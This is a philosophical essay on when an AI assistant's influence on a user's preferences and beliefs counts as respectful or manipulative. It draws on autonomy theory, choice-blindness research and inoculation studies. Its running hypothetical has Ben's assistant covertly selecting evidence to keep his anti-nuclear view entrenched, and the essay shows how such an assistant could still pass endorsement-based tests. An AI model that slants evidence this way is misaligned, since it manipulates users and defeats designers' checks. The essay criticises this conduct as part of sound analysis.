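One of Ashton and Franklin's two further categories is *conative preferences*, which concern what a person would like to prefer in future. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them more, because he feels he is missing out. They say that a system that stopped someone from satisfying such a wish could trap them in an unwanted state, so they recognize that keeping a preference fixed can be harmful. Ben, however, wants to be in the state he is in.

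*Preference-change preferences* are preferences about how one's preferences change, and here Ben does differ from the others. People generally approve of changing through knowledge and experience they have sought out. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing a person's preferences without permission. It can be manipulation even if the person knows about it and understands how it works. Ben might well object to an assistant that chooses his evidence according to what he already thinks, and he could do so while still opposing nuclear power.

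Ashton and Franklin propose that, before making a recommendation, a system could describe how it would change the user's preferences, if the system could predict this, and ask whether the user was comfortable with the change. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents before they watch it. They also suggest that a system tell users what it has inferred about them. If it had inferred that a user liked 1970s musicals, the user could confirm this or ask it to treat the evidence as an anomaly.

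The second suggestion may be more useful for Ben. His assistant could tell him that it has recorded his opposition to nuclear power and ask whether he wants it to use this when choosing evidence. The first suggestion would need a small addition, because a system that asks permission only when it predicts that it will change a preference would never ask Ben. It would also have to ask when it predicts that it will prevent a change that would otherwise have happened. That requires estimating how Ben's views would develop without the assistant, which is uncertain for the reasons already described.

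Ashton and Franklin admit that asking would not end manipulation, since a system could first influence the meta-preferences and then obtain consent legitimately. They don't know how easy this would be, but they argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish. But an assistant may talk to someone for years, which may give it more influence over their meta-preferences than a single exposure to a restaurant would have.

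### Approval at the end

Kanwal and Tran ask for the person's verdict afterwards. Their reason is that an experience which feels costly at the time may later seem worthwhile, while something that satisfies a momentary want may later cause regret. They write τ for the whole course of a person's dealings with a system, including the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the system's actions and the way it presents things. If *T* is the time of evaluation and θ*ₜ* stands for the person's preferences at time *t*, their constraint is

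*D*(τ; θ*_T*) ≤ ε

where *D* is the person's dissatisfaction by those final preferences and ε is the tolerance.

Ana's assistant should pass. If she eats dinner without meat for a year and is glad she did, *D* is low even though the assistant annoyed her on some evenings. But Ben's *D* is low too. If his assistant has kept him firmly opposed to nuclear power and he knows nothing about the methods it used, he will remember a year of helpful answers. An assistant therefore passes more easily the more completely it entrenches a person's views.

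Kanwal and Tran do not rely on this constraint alone, but several of their other constraints have the same gap. They want a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values to support one another, and Ben's may do so perfectly. Their rule against increasing factual error does not help if Ben began with an exaggerated idea of the danger from reactors, because an assistant can maintain the exaggeration without increasing it. They also want systems to preserve a person's ability to develop differently, and to be more cautious when they are less certain about what the person wants. But someone with an entrenched view gives very consistent signals, so the system may become confident and less cautious.

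### Why a higher-order desire should have authority

In an older objection to the idea of higher-order approval, Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is also a desire. Ana's second-order volition in favour of abstaining is supposed to make her wish to abstain more truly hers, but it only adds another contender to the conflict. A person might not care which of their second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict does not care which of his cravings wins. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question again, and so on without end.

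Frankfurt anticipated the objection that each higher-order desire needs a further one to endorse it. He wrote that when people identify decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no question arises about the next one. Watson finds this reply either lame or an admission that the commitment matters rather than its position in the hierarchy. If being decisive means only that the person refuses to ask about the next order, the stopping point is arbitrary.

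The objection matters in Ben's case because an assistant could flatter him for not wavering, which would strengthen both his opposition to nuclear power and his wish to keep opposing it. If higher-order approval had authority just because it was higher-order, an assistant could turn an entrenched view into an endorsed one by influencing that approval.

Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded his first account of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt's new answer compares the person to someone checking a sum who at some point settles on an answer and stops. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the person decides that no further checking is warranted, and can do so while accepting that they may have reason to revise the answer later. Stopping for this reason is much less arbitrary than refusing to continue.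 Peeters thinks the new answer ends the regress, but he does not think it establishes what makes someone a person.

But it doesn't help with Ben. Suppose he checks his sum five times on the same faulty calculator, gets the same answer each time, and reasonably concludes that he can stop checking. Similarly, if he asks his assistant five times whether he is right about nuclear power, each answer will make asking again seem less necessary.

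Watson's own account gives authority to a person's values, the ends and principles they would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. Combined with the person's factual beliefs, these values produce a judgement about what to do, and people act freely when that judgement moves them. They can criticize some of their values by appealing to others, but nobody can step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view. Watson can therefore explain the special standing of values without appealing to a hierarchy of desires.

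It also fits Ana's case. Watson observes that some desires affect a person's judgement, so that the object seems worth having only while the person wants it. Ana's remark that one steak would hardly matter may be such a judgement, but probably isn't if she still thinks so the next morning. Watson also describes people who recoil from divorce because of their upbringing, although they no longer see any justification for staying married. Chloe could likewise ask whether she would defend her faith or would only feel guilty about leaving it.

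But Ben also passes Watson's test. His actions follow from his judgement, which follows from his values and his factual beliefs. The slant comes in through those beliefs, which the test takes as given. Watson and Frankfurt mainly discuss cravings and compulsions, which put people at odds with themselves, but Ben has no such inner conflict.

*Disputing Autonomy* divides the hierarchical theories by how they answer the regress, calling Frankfurt's and Bratman's "structural" and Dworkin's "procedural". It argues that neither kind can explain how people claim autonomy for themselves, or how others dispute and settle those claims. Lang's Anchoring Problem is a practical case of this, since an assistant has to decide whether to take Ana's word without being able to see the structure of her will.

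### Which self should approve, and what should they know?

Kanwal and Tran note that their constraint depends on when it is evaluated. As alternatives, they mention requiring endorsement over a period or adding up later regret, with less weight on distant regret. In an invented example of these choices, dissatisfaction with the assistant runs from 0 to 1, and designers tolerate at most 0.2.

| Who judges | Ana's assistant | Ben's assistant |
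|---|---|---|
| The person at the start, told what the assistant will do | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| The person midway (Ana in the restaurant, Ben unaware of the slant) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| The person at the end, knowing only what they already know | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The person at the end, told what the assistant did | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Both assistants pass the constraint as written, with *T* at the end and no disclosure. If *T* fell during Ana's dinner, her reminders would fail and Ben's slanted evidence would pass, which is the opposite of the right result. Requiring approval at every moment also rules out Ana's assistant. Averaging approval over the year would probably allow it, but the result would depend on how many of the measurements were taken while she was in a restaurant.

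Asking both people with full disclosure gives the intended answers, whether they are asked at the start or at the end. Disclosure seems to be the main reason, which fits the definition of reflective endorsement, since it requires the person to know the relevant facts. Ben gave his low score at the end without knowing about the assistant's methods, so it hardly counts as approval of them.

Disclosure might mean only telling Ben that the assistant had favoured evidence against nuclear power. He would then know that he had missed something but not what it was, and his beliefs about accidents and coal would be much the same. To reconsider his view, he would also need the missing evidence, preferably from another source, since an assistant that slanted the original evidence might slant the correction.

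Even then, Ben might be pleased and say that the assistant had saved him from a year of industry propaganda. If he is thoroughly entrenched, he will judge the omitted evidence by the standards the assistant has helped him keep, and his 0.60 could fall to 0.05. Only his earlier self would then object. Giving the earlier self a veto would catch this case, but it could also block good changes. A man who begins therapy attached to his unhealthy patterns of thought might reject treatment that he would later be grateful for, so the treatment would fail a test that required both selves to approve. Ana's arrangement passes that test, provided that we don't count her view while she is looking at the steak.

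Leaving out the restaurant Ana is reasonable, but endorsement alone does not justify it. Something else has to make the Sunday Ana the better judge. Watson would say that she judged in a cool moment, Bratman that she had a policy, and defenders of self-binding that she asked in advance.

One could also ask what Ben *would* approve of if he knew everything relevant. Frankfurt briefly considers a similar change to his own theory, under which a thing's importance would depend on whether people would care about it if they were properly acquainted with it, and he says his theory could accommodate this. But the fully informed Ben doesn't exist, so someone has to predict his verdict, and a designer who favours nuclear power may easily imagine that Ben would come to favour it too.

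### Whether approval can be induced

All of these tests depend on people being able to report their own attitudes fairly well, and research on "choice blindness" gives some reason to doubt that they can. In these experiments, researchers secretly alter a person's answer and then ask the person to explain it. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did this with moral attitudes in 2012. Participants marked on a paper form how far they agreed with moral statements, and the researchers then secretly reversed some of the statements while leaving the marks in place. When asked to go through their answers, many participants failed to notice at least some of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of the views they had marked.

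Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that the effect could outlast the conversation. They altered people's answers about political issues and measured the same attitudes again later, including at a separate session. The attitudes had moved towards the altered answers, and had moved further among participants who had given arguments for those answers. They found the same pattern in a second experiment.

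An assistant with memory could do something similar by accident. Suppose Ben asked a worried question about nuclear power, and the assistant wrongly recorded that he opposed it. If it later asked him to explain his opposition, he might produce reasons and come to believe them. Asking him to reflect, which is supposed to reveal what he endorses, would then have helped to create it.

Other research supports this. Kanwal and Tran review studies showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, and that the wording and order of questions affect their answers. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both describe the same odds. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for a preference affects how that preference forms. This raises a difficulty for their own constraint, which depends on asking for a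 verdict, and for Ashton and Franklin's consent questions. The same setting could be described as "Shall I keep you from being misled about nuclear power?" or "Shall I leave out evidence that you might find persuasive?", and a person might answer the two questions differently.

These experiments are limited evidence about someone like Ana. Participants in the choice-blindness studies caught and corrected many of the alterations. Some of those who didn't may have been going along with the experimenter, although that would not easily explain attitudes that had still shifted at a later session. Marking an answer on a survey also takes far less commitment than giving up meat for ten years. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing something changes how people value it mostly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. On that evidence, induced approval is a greater danger for someone with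 a passing opinion, as Ben had when he first mentioned nuclear power, than for someone with a considered view. But the same review cites evidence that people persist in failing courses of action because of what they have already invested, so Ana's ten years might make her reluctant to reconsider even without an assistant.

A defender of endorsement can accept all this and reply that the experiments show how easily people can be wrong about what they endorse, not that endorsement is unimportant. A participant who learns of the trick can disown the answer, and it seems right to let them because they never held that view. The defender can add that nobody can judge influence without any human reflection. Anyone who decides that Ben's approval is unreliable is relying on their own approval of some other standard, which may also have come from a one-sided source.

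This reply gives designers good reason to ask more than once, word questions neutrally, disclose what the system has been doing, and give more weight to approval that survives contrary evidence. But it works less well for factual beliefs than for values and commitments. Ana's approval is part of what makes vegetarianism her commitment, whereas Dev's belief that vaccines don't cause autism is true regardless of Dev's approval. Someone who believed the opposite might see every argument, dismiss it, and still wholeheartedly want an assistant to agree with them.

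The reply also means that a person's approval is only evidence that an influence was respectful, not proof, because approval counts only when it would survive disclosure, contrary evidence and neutral questioning. Frankfurt could insist that a wholehearted will is a person's own however it arose. He would then have to accept that a sufficiently thorough manipulator leaves its victim with nothing to object to, even though most people would want to know what the manipulator had done.

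## The view that history and openness to reasons decide

A thorough manipulator can secure a person's approval, so two other positions hold that approval is not enough. Under one, it matters how the person came to keep a view. Under the other, it matters whether the person would still give it up if they encountered a good reason to. Some philosophers require a view to meet both conditions.

### Finding out where a view came from

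The philosopher John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy in 1991, and Mele (1993) quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. Under this test, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

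In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks the slightly different question of whether people would feel alienated from a trait if they thought about it now, knowing how it came about. People are alienated from a trait when they want to reject it and feel constricted by it, as if by an outside force. He imagines a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary politics only because someone kidnapped and tortured her years ago, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question.

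Christman's test depends on how a person feels about a trait, given its history. He allows that people can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out. Similarly, if Ben reads the missing evidence and still opposes nuclear power, the view is his own by this test, however angry he is with his assistant. That seems right. But a designer who wants to know whether the *assistant* treated Ben properly has to ask him whether he objects to how it kept him supplied with reasons. Ben also held his view before the assistant began selecting evidence, so the history that matters is mostly about how he kept the view, while Christman's examples are mostly about how people acquire one.

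Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, thinks the test is too weak, because it seems to exclude only alienation so deep that people cannot present a minimally settled self to others. If Ben learned what his assistant had done and merely became uneasy about his opinion, he would still pass the test. But a test that excluded every kind of alienation would be too strict, since most people have mixed feelings about something in themselves.

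Weimer (2009) also raises a difficulty in *Beyond History*: people react to their history with the minds they have now, and a manipulator may have shaped those minds. Christman tries to avoid this problem by requiring that nothing distort the person's reflection. His examples of distortion include drugs, intimidation and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. The dispute about Ben is more or less over whether a year of slanted evidence also counts as distortion.

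### Going around a person's judgement

Alfred Mele focuses on what the manipulator did. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, a philosopher called Ann works extremely hard because over the years she has come to value that life. Her dean wants the same output from a colleague and hires brainwashers, who give the colleague Ann's values. The two women would now say they endorse the same things. The colleague can still reflect, but as Weimer points out, she will mostly use the implanted values to judge the rest of her life and seldom judge the values themselves.

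Mele holds, roughly, that a person is compelled to have a value if it arose in a way that *bypassed* their capacities for controlling their own mental life and they are practically unable to shed it as a result. Those capacities include assessing one's values and identifying with them after informed, critical reflection. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, so Ana would not count as her assistant's victim even if it worked by distracting her before she could think about the steak.

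Ben's case is harder to account for. He read what his assistant gave him and drew reasonable conclusions, so his judgement was working all along, and he could probably drop the view too. Applying Mele's idea to him stretches it, because it was designed for brainwashing, whereas an assistant mostly influences people's opinions through their reasoning. Someone who wants to extend the idea anyway could point to the word "informed" and say that hidden selection got around Ben's ability to reflect on a fair sample of the evidence.

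In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discusses *adaptive preferences*. These form without any manipulator, when people stop wanting what they cannot have without noticing the change. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training one's own desires, as Ana has done. He also suggests a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. A preference that merely adapted to the available options tends to switch back when the options change, whereas one learned by trying both options tends to last.

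This may explain why Ben has no complaint. Perhaps he once enjoyed reading long debates, but his assistant stopped offering them and he now thinks they are a waste of time. If a friend sent him a good one and he became absorbed in it, his indifference would probably have been sour grapes. His approval of the assistant would then be partly a product of what it had stopped offering.

### Views that nobody chose

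Defenders of endorsement object that every conviction has outside causes. Chloe might have been an atheist if she had grown up with the family next door.

But neither Christman nor Mele disqualifies a view just because the person didn't choose its cause. Christman disqualifies it if the person would disown it on learning the cause, and Mele does so if the cause bypassed the person's judgement and left them unable to give the view up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy says that a plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous. It also warns against requiring people to form their plans independently of others, because someone can freely choose to live under another's authority. A theory that denied this would limit autonomy to ways of life the theorist approves of.

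A stronger form of the objection is that Chloe would judge her religious upbringing by standards she acquired from it. Christman's rule about distorted reflection helps only in extreme cases. A better reply is that her present abilities matter at least as much as her past, because parents who teach a child a creed and also teach her to argue give her the means to reject the creed.

### Whether the view can still change

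In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for keeping views open to challenge. Even a true opinion, he wrote, will become "a dead dogma, not a living truth" if people do not discuss it fully and often. They will forget the reasons for it and eventually its meaning. His main example was Christianity, whose followers, he thought, assented to the maxims of the New Testament without letting them guide their conduct.

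Chloe's request for replies to her critics only partly meets Mill's standard. He thought people should hear objections from someone who believes them, not just from their own teachers, accompanied by refutations. Dev falls further short if he took his belief about vaccines from a headline, and Mill would say he holds a true belief as a prejudice.

Later philosophers have tried to define openness to challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some say that being autonomous means having a general capacity to respond to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, writing about moral responsibility in 1998, divided this capacity into *receptivity* (recognising reasons) and *reactivity* (acting on them).

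Weimer shows how people can lose the ability to give up an attitude or the ability to reconsider it. Alice, whom he borrows from Mele, is an addiction researcher who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study it. When she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought, she judges that she should stop but finds she can't. Beth has the willpower to stop but is too absorbed in the drug to consider the question sensibly. Weimer therefore requires that people be disposed and able to review an attitude rationally when unexpected evidence calls for it, and able to give it up if the review goes against it.

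This view allows for firmness. Martin Luther reportedly said he could "do no other" than stand by his beliefs, and Weimer thinks those beliefs may have been fully his own. They would seem less so if someone had brought Luther reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on, and he had been unable to take it in.

People may also leave a view unexamined for years, and may dismiss without thought an argument they have already weighed. Luther need not reconsider a defence of indulgences that he has studied and rejected, though a reformer who had never met it might have to. By this standard Ana can ignore the thought that one steak would hardly matter, since she has presumably considered it many times in ten years. (Whether her resolution should resist reconsideration for other reasons is a question about self-binding.)

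Weimer rejects Richard Arneson's suggestion that people may decide for themselves how much counterevidence should trigger a review. If Alice resolved to reconsider only when her husband asked her to, news that the drug was more dangerous than expected would still give her a reason to reconsider, even if he said nothing. Ben may be relying on his assistant in much the same way, assuming it would tell him if anything important turned up.

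### Two people at 90 per cent

People's confidence in a belief does not show how open they are to evidence. Suppose Eve and Finn live near a reactor and are both 90 per cent confident that it leaks. An inspector then reports that it doesn't. A competent, honest inspector would report no leak 90 per cent of the time if there were none and 10 per cent of the time if there were one, so such a report is nine times as likely if Eve and Finn are wrong.

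Eve and Finn are both 90 per cent confident that there is a leak, which means odds of 9 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, they should divide those odds by how many times likelier the inspector's report would be if there were no leak. Eve trusts the inspector and puts that figure at nine, so her odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. Someone has taught Finn to discount inspectors, so he puts it at only 1.5, and his odds fall to 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. Eve's view was much more revisable, even though they started with the same stated confidence.

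Finn could have reached his figure of 1.5 by believing there is a 40 per cent chance that the inspector is honest and a 60 per cent chance that he would report no leak whatever he found. The probability of a clean report is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.96 if there is no leak and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.64 if there is one, and the ratio of the two is 1.5.

The effect of more clean reports depends on whether Finn judges each inspector separately or thinks they are either all honest or all lying together.

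| Clean reports | Eve trusts the inspectors | Finn doubts each one separately | Finn suspects a joint cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 54% | 87% |

The last column is worrying because Finn is slightly surer of the leak after five clean reports than after one. Honest inspectors would occasionally raise a false alarm, so an unbroken run of clean reports makes a cover-up look more likely.

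Yet Finn's arithmetic is correct. If the inspectorate has a record of clearing leaky reactors, 86 per cent may be the right answer to the first report and Eve is being gullible. We can't say that someone has entrenched Finn's view without knowing whether his distrust is warranted.

### Leaving evidence out and discrediting it

Ben's assistant leaves things out, but it has not taught him to distrust anybody. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, calls a social structure that omits relevant voices an *epistemic bubble*, and one that discredits them an *echo chamber*. A bubble is fairly fragile. If Ben came across a newspaper article that made the comparison with deaths from coal, he would have no special reason to dismiss it.

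The revisability test doesn't account for this. Revisability is how readily a person would change a view when given good reasons, and by that definition Ben may be very open-minded. But his assistant has made his view harder to revise by making him less likely to encounter such reasons. A test of entrenchment therefore has to cover both the evidence people are likely to see and how they would respond to it.

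Omission can also reduce the effect of the opposing evidence that does reach a person. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who treats each extra copy of the same newspaper as further confirmation of its headline. Suppose a year of similar answers raised Ben's confidence from 90 to 98 per cent. Evidence nine times likelier if he was wrong than if he was right would then lower his confidence only to about 84 per cent, even if he trusted that evidence completely.

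In an echo chamber, exposure to contrary evidence may do nothing or make things worse. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a Washington pizza restaurant was the site of a child sex trafficking ring. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. The online forum where the theory had grown decided that he was a paid actor. Its members already had a story that explained any contrary evidence, so they took the evidence as confirmation. Like Finn with his cover-up theory, they treated independent sources as one source.

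Such warnings are common in politics, often in the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". Begby (2021) argues in *Evidential Preemption* that they can affect what it is rational to believe, as well as what people do believe. If Ben is justified in trusting a speaker's claim, he is normally justified in assuming that the speaker based it on a large and representative sample of the evidence. He learns from the warning that the speaker has already taken the opposing claim into account. Because he then expects to hear that claim, hearing it should change his mind less than it otherwise would.

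Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning has little force of its own. If a passer-by says that a Supreme Court decision was wrong but that others will defend it, a listener who then meets a defender has no reason to ignore them. A professor of constitutional law can give the listener a reason to disregard pundits, but only because of her expertise, which would have counted against the pundits even without the warning. If she warns that other professors will disagree, she reveals that people as well informed as she is reject her view, and the listener should immediately become less confident in it. For Butzer, a warning mainly changes when a rational listener takes account of the disagreement.

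Begby's reply to a similar criticism by Thomas Kelly concerns a listener who has good reason to trust one speaker and knows nothing about the other. He thinks the warning does protect the trusted speaker's claim in that case. Butzer answers that learning of the disagreement should still lower the listener's confidence a little. Butzer seems to me right about what the warning alone adds, but their dispute matters less for assistants than it might appear, because both philosophers rely on the listener having good reason to trust the speaker.

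Ben has good grounds for trusting his assistant, which has been right about recipes, tax forms and train times. If it told him that the industry would bring up deaths from coal, and that this was a distraction, he could discount the comparison without reasoning badly, so testing only for irrationality in Ben would not reveal any.

### Inoculation

Psychologists have studied a similar technique since the early 1960s. William McGuire compared it to vaccination. Seeing a weak version of the opposing case, along with a refutation, should help people resist a stronger version later. He and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this in 1961 on beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale of agreement, students who saw no attack on the belief averaged 12.6, and those who saw only an attack averaged 6.6. Reading supporting arguments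 before the attack raised the average only to 7.4, while reading objections with refutations raised it to 10.3.

These beliefs were close to Mill's dead dogmas, and they were easy to shift. That complicates the idea that openness to change is a virtue. Dev might abandon his belief about vaccines after one slick video, and an assistant that explained the evidence to him would make the belief more stable and better founded. Responding to *good* reasons is what matters, and that includes resisting bad ones.

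Sander van der Linden and colleagues applied inoculation to climate change in 2017. Americans who were told that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimates of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared among those who also saw a misleading petition. A general warning that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, and adding specific facts about what was wrong with the petition preserved about two thirds. The general warning resembles Begby's preemption, while the specific facts gave people something they could check.

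Inoculation can also make people suspicious of everything. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach players to spot fake news. They found that players became more likely to call both true and false news false, and no better at telling them apart. Other forms of inoculation seem to do better. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found that short videos about manipulation techniques helped viewers distinguish manipulative posts from neutral ones. An experiment that shows people only falsehoods cannot distinguish general distrust from good judgement, because both produce the right answer.

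### Preparing Chloe for her critics

Suppose Chloe asks how to answer people who say that a good God would not allow children to suffer. Her assistant could write that critics always bring this up, usually because they are angry with religion, and that she needn't worry about it. Or it could set out the argument as a thoughtful atheist would, explain the reply that free will requires the possibility of evil, and mention that this reply doesn't easily explain the suffering caused by earthquakes.

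Both answers prepare her, and both might leave her faith just as strong. But the first lowers her opinion of the critics and gives her nothing to assess. It also goes beyond her request for replies to their arguments. The second is much more like education, because she could use what she learned to decide that the atheist was right.

One way to tell the two apart is to see how she responds to an argument the assistant never mentioned. If she weighs it, she has learned something about the subject, but if she dismisses it because of who made it, she has learned to distrust a group. This sign is imperfect. Papageorgis and McGuire found that refuting some objections also protected people against others they hadn't seen. Honest teaching may have the same side effect, perhaps because a student who has seen several objections fail expects the next one to fail too.

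Sometimes distrust of a whole group is correct. Nguyen gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise, who would have been wise to believe that most people were untrustworthy and out to undermine the truth. He also admits that if someone supports therapy to change people's sexual orientation, he dismisses their views on any moral or social topic. Nobody can check everything, so everyone needs shortcuts like this. An echo chamber goes wrong by discrediting outsiders for being outsiders, regardless of how reliable they are.

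Dev has a better reason to discount a stranger's video about vaccines and autism. Such videos would circulate whether or not vaccines caused autism, so one more is almost no evidence of a link. A careful review of dozens of studies, however, would probably have reached a different conclusion if there were one. His assistant can explain this without insulting anyone.

### Beliefs that arrive ready-made

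An assistant can make a person's beliefs harder to revise without discrediting anyone, by supplying conclusions that the person never works through. Guingrich and colleagues describe three stages of *belief offloading*. A person adopts a belief at least partly because of how an AI system presented it, then reasons or acts on it, and then keeps relying on it in other situations. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and starts going to Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. Over time the newcomer becomes a Waitrose shopper, and other people see them as one. Months later a friend points out that Aldi is cheaper and that most of their friends shop there. The newcomer would have chosen Aldi too if they had thought about what they cared about.

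The newcomer hasn't reconsidered Waitrose because the question never came up again, not because an argument for it made them stubborn. Guingrich and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to keep a belief without scrutiny when a system gives them a settled conclusion (*automated* offloading) than when they question the system and work through its reasons (*assisted* offloading). People may then feel that a belief is their own even though they have become less responsive to reasons that bear on it.

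The account fits Ben imperfectly because its first condition requires the commitment to arise from the system's output, and he already opposed nuclear power. It fits his supporting beliefs better. He may have got the idea from the assistant that reactors always run over budget, or that a particular campaign group is the most reliable source. Guingrich and colleagues call beliefs that rest on earlier offloaded ones *non-basic*, and a belief about which sources to trust can produce many of them. Correcting one claim about costs would leave his other supporting beliefs in place.

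Guingrich and colleagues leave open whether anything measurable predicts which adopted beliefs will last, and whether people can offload every kind of belief, including moral commitments.

### The trouble with measuring revisability

The direct way to find out whether Ben would change his mind is to give him good reasons and see whether he does. But he has not asked for a debate, and an assistant that tested every user this way would also challenge Ana and Chloe. Whether or not unrequested counterargument is paternalistic, it may change what it is supposed to measure. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her marriage. Even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever, her husband is likely to be shaken, and Christman thinks that something similar can happen within one person's mind. The choice-blindness experiments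 give another reason for caution, since asking people to defend a position can help create it.

The result would also be hard to interpret. Chloe might have thought about the suffering of children for years and heard this objection many times, or she might have learned to despise anyone who raises it. In either case she wouldn't move when an assistant presented the objection, and only her history would distinguish the two cases. Scoring the response also requires a view about how far a person *ought* to move. The example of Eve and Finn gave that number as nine. Engineers might estimate such a number for a claim about reactor safety, but for an argument about God, nobody can give a number that both Chloe and her critics would accept.

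A gentler method is for an assistant to ask Ben what would change his mind, though people may be poor judges of this. He might say he would accept nuclear power if it were as safe as wind, without knowing how the two compare. Another gentle method is for developers to examine the assistant instead of Ben. They could ask it the same question about the planned reactor with and without its memory of his opinion, and compare which facts appear. That would reveal the slant in his evidence, but they would still not know how much weight he would give the missing facts if he saw them.

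## The view that people may ask to be held to their commitments

Ana might seem rather closed-minded if someone measured how open she was to giving up vegetarianism while she was reading the menu. She would be pleased with that result, because she asked her assistant to help her stay committed at such moments. Defenders of self-binding think that people who know when their judgement tends to fail may arrange to rely on it less at those times.

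Ana's assistant has made her view harder to revise, but she gave informed consent, so this is not induced entrenchment. The arrangement becomes a problem when she says she has changed her mind.

### Leaving a decision alone

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), the philosopher Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the very desires it was supposed to defeat. On this view, a man who keeps vowing to give up meat and keeps giving in is weak-willed, but one who thinks he should give it up and has never intended to is inconsistent.

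It is not obvious how a resolution can make it reasonable to resist temptation. Holton imagines a young, healthy smoker who wants to stop soon. One more cigarette would do her little harm and help her start the day well. If she has resolved to stop next week, she has no reason to skip it, but if she has resolved to stop today, smoking it seems unreasonable. Yet people can't normally give themselves a reason to do something just by deciding to do it.

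Holton answers that a resolution gives her a reason not to *reconsider*, at least when the craving prompts her to. If she does reconsider, her resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may decide to smoke. In the lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), he says it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that one should change course, and then not do so, but it is not irrational to refuse to reconsider, even if reconsidering would have led to a change. He defends the habit of not reconsidering on the grounds that people who have it tend to do better at achieving their long-term goals.

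The habit has limits. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and then finds the thirst far worse than expected, is merely stubborn to continue. Carl Ginet, reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, adds that people who make an ordinary resolution expect any later change of judgement to be a mistake. On Sunday, Ana would say it would be a mistake to change her mind because one steak would hardly matter. She probably wouldn't say the same about changing it because of a diagnosis of severe anaemia, so such a diagnosis should reopen the question even if it arrives during dinner.

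Holton also distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from *rehearsing* it, which means reminding oneself of it without putting it in doubt. Rehearsal can easily turn into reconsideration. In Walter Mischel's experiments, young children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited, and those who could see the two cookies were far worse at waiting than those who couldn't. Holton cites other work in which thinking about the benefits of resisting made people more likely to give in, unless those benefits were much larger than the benefits of yielding. Ana's assistant reminds her of her reasons, which may start the debate she wanted to avoid. A short reminder such as "You decided this on Sunday, and there's a risotto" might work better than a paragraph about animal suffering.

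### Discouragement and hostile surroundings

People also give up because they stop believing they can succeed. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, think that refusing to reconsider is a bad policy here because quitting is often right. They propose that a person who has committed to a goal should need more evidence before becoming more pessimistic about reaching it. A student choosing between subjects can reasonably drop English after one disastrous grade, but once she has committed to physics, one bad exam should no longer be enough to make her more pessimistic about succeeding.

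She should still pay attention to the exam, which may show that she needs to study differently. If bad results accumulate, she should eventually lower her expectations sharply. The higher threshold applies only where the evidence leaves room for reasonable disagreement, so it doesn't help an adult who has never run a mile in under ten minutes and resolves to become a world-class runner. Morton and Paul also think people with little money may do better to stay sensitive to signs of failure, since a student who persists with a course and fails it could lose her funding. An assistant that encouraged everyone to persevere would therefore serve some people badly.

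*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that this account makes it hard to connect how people reason before they commit with how they reason afterwards. The same bad grade that would have kept the student from taking up physics doesn't make her quit once she has started. Morton and Paul accept this difference as part of commitment. But their argument doesn't cover people who stop valuing the goal, so it can help Ana when she thinks "I'll never manage this" and not when she thinks "I no longer see anything wrong with eating meat".

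A similar question arises about beliefs. Heather Battaly, in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. She thinks it is normally a vice but can be a virtue in an "epistemically hostile" environment, such as one full of falsehoods and unreliable sources. If Dev's feed fills with rumours about vaccines, he may be right to scroll past them, and he could ask his assistant to filter them out.

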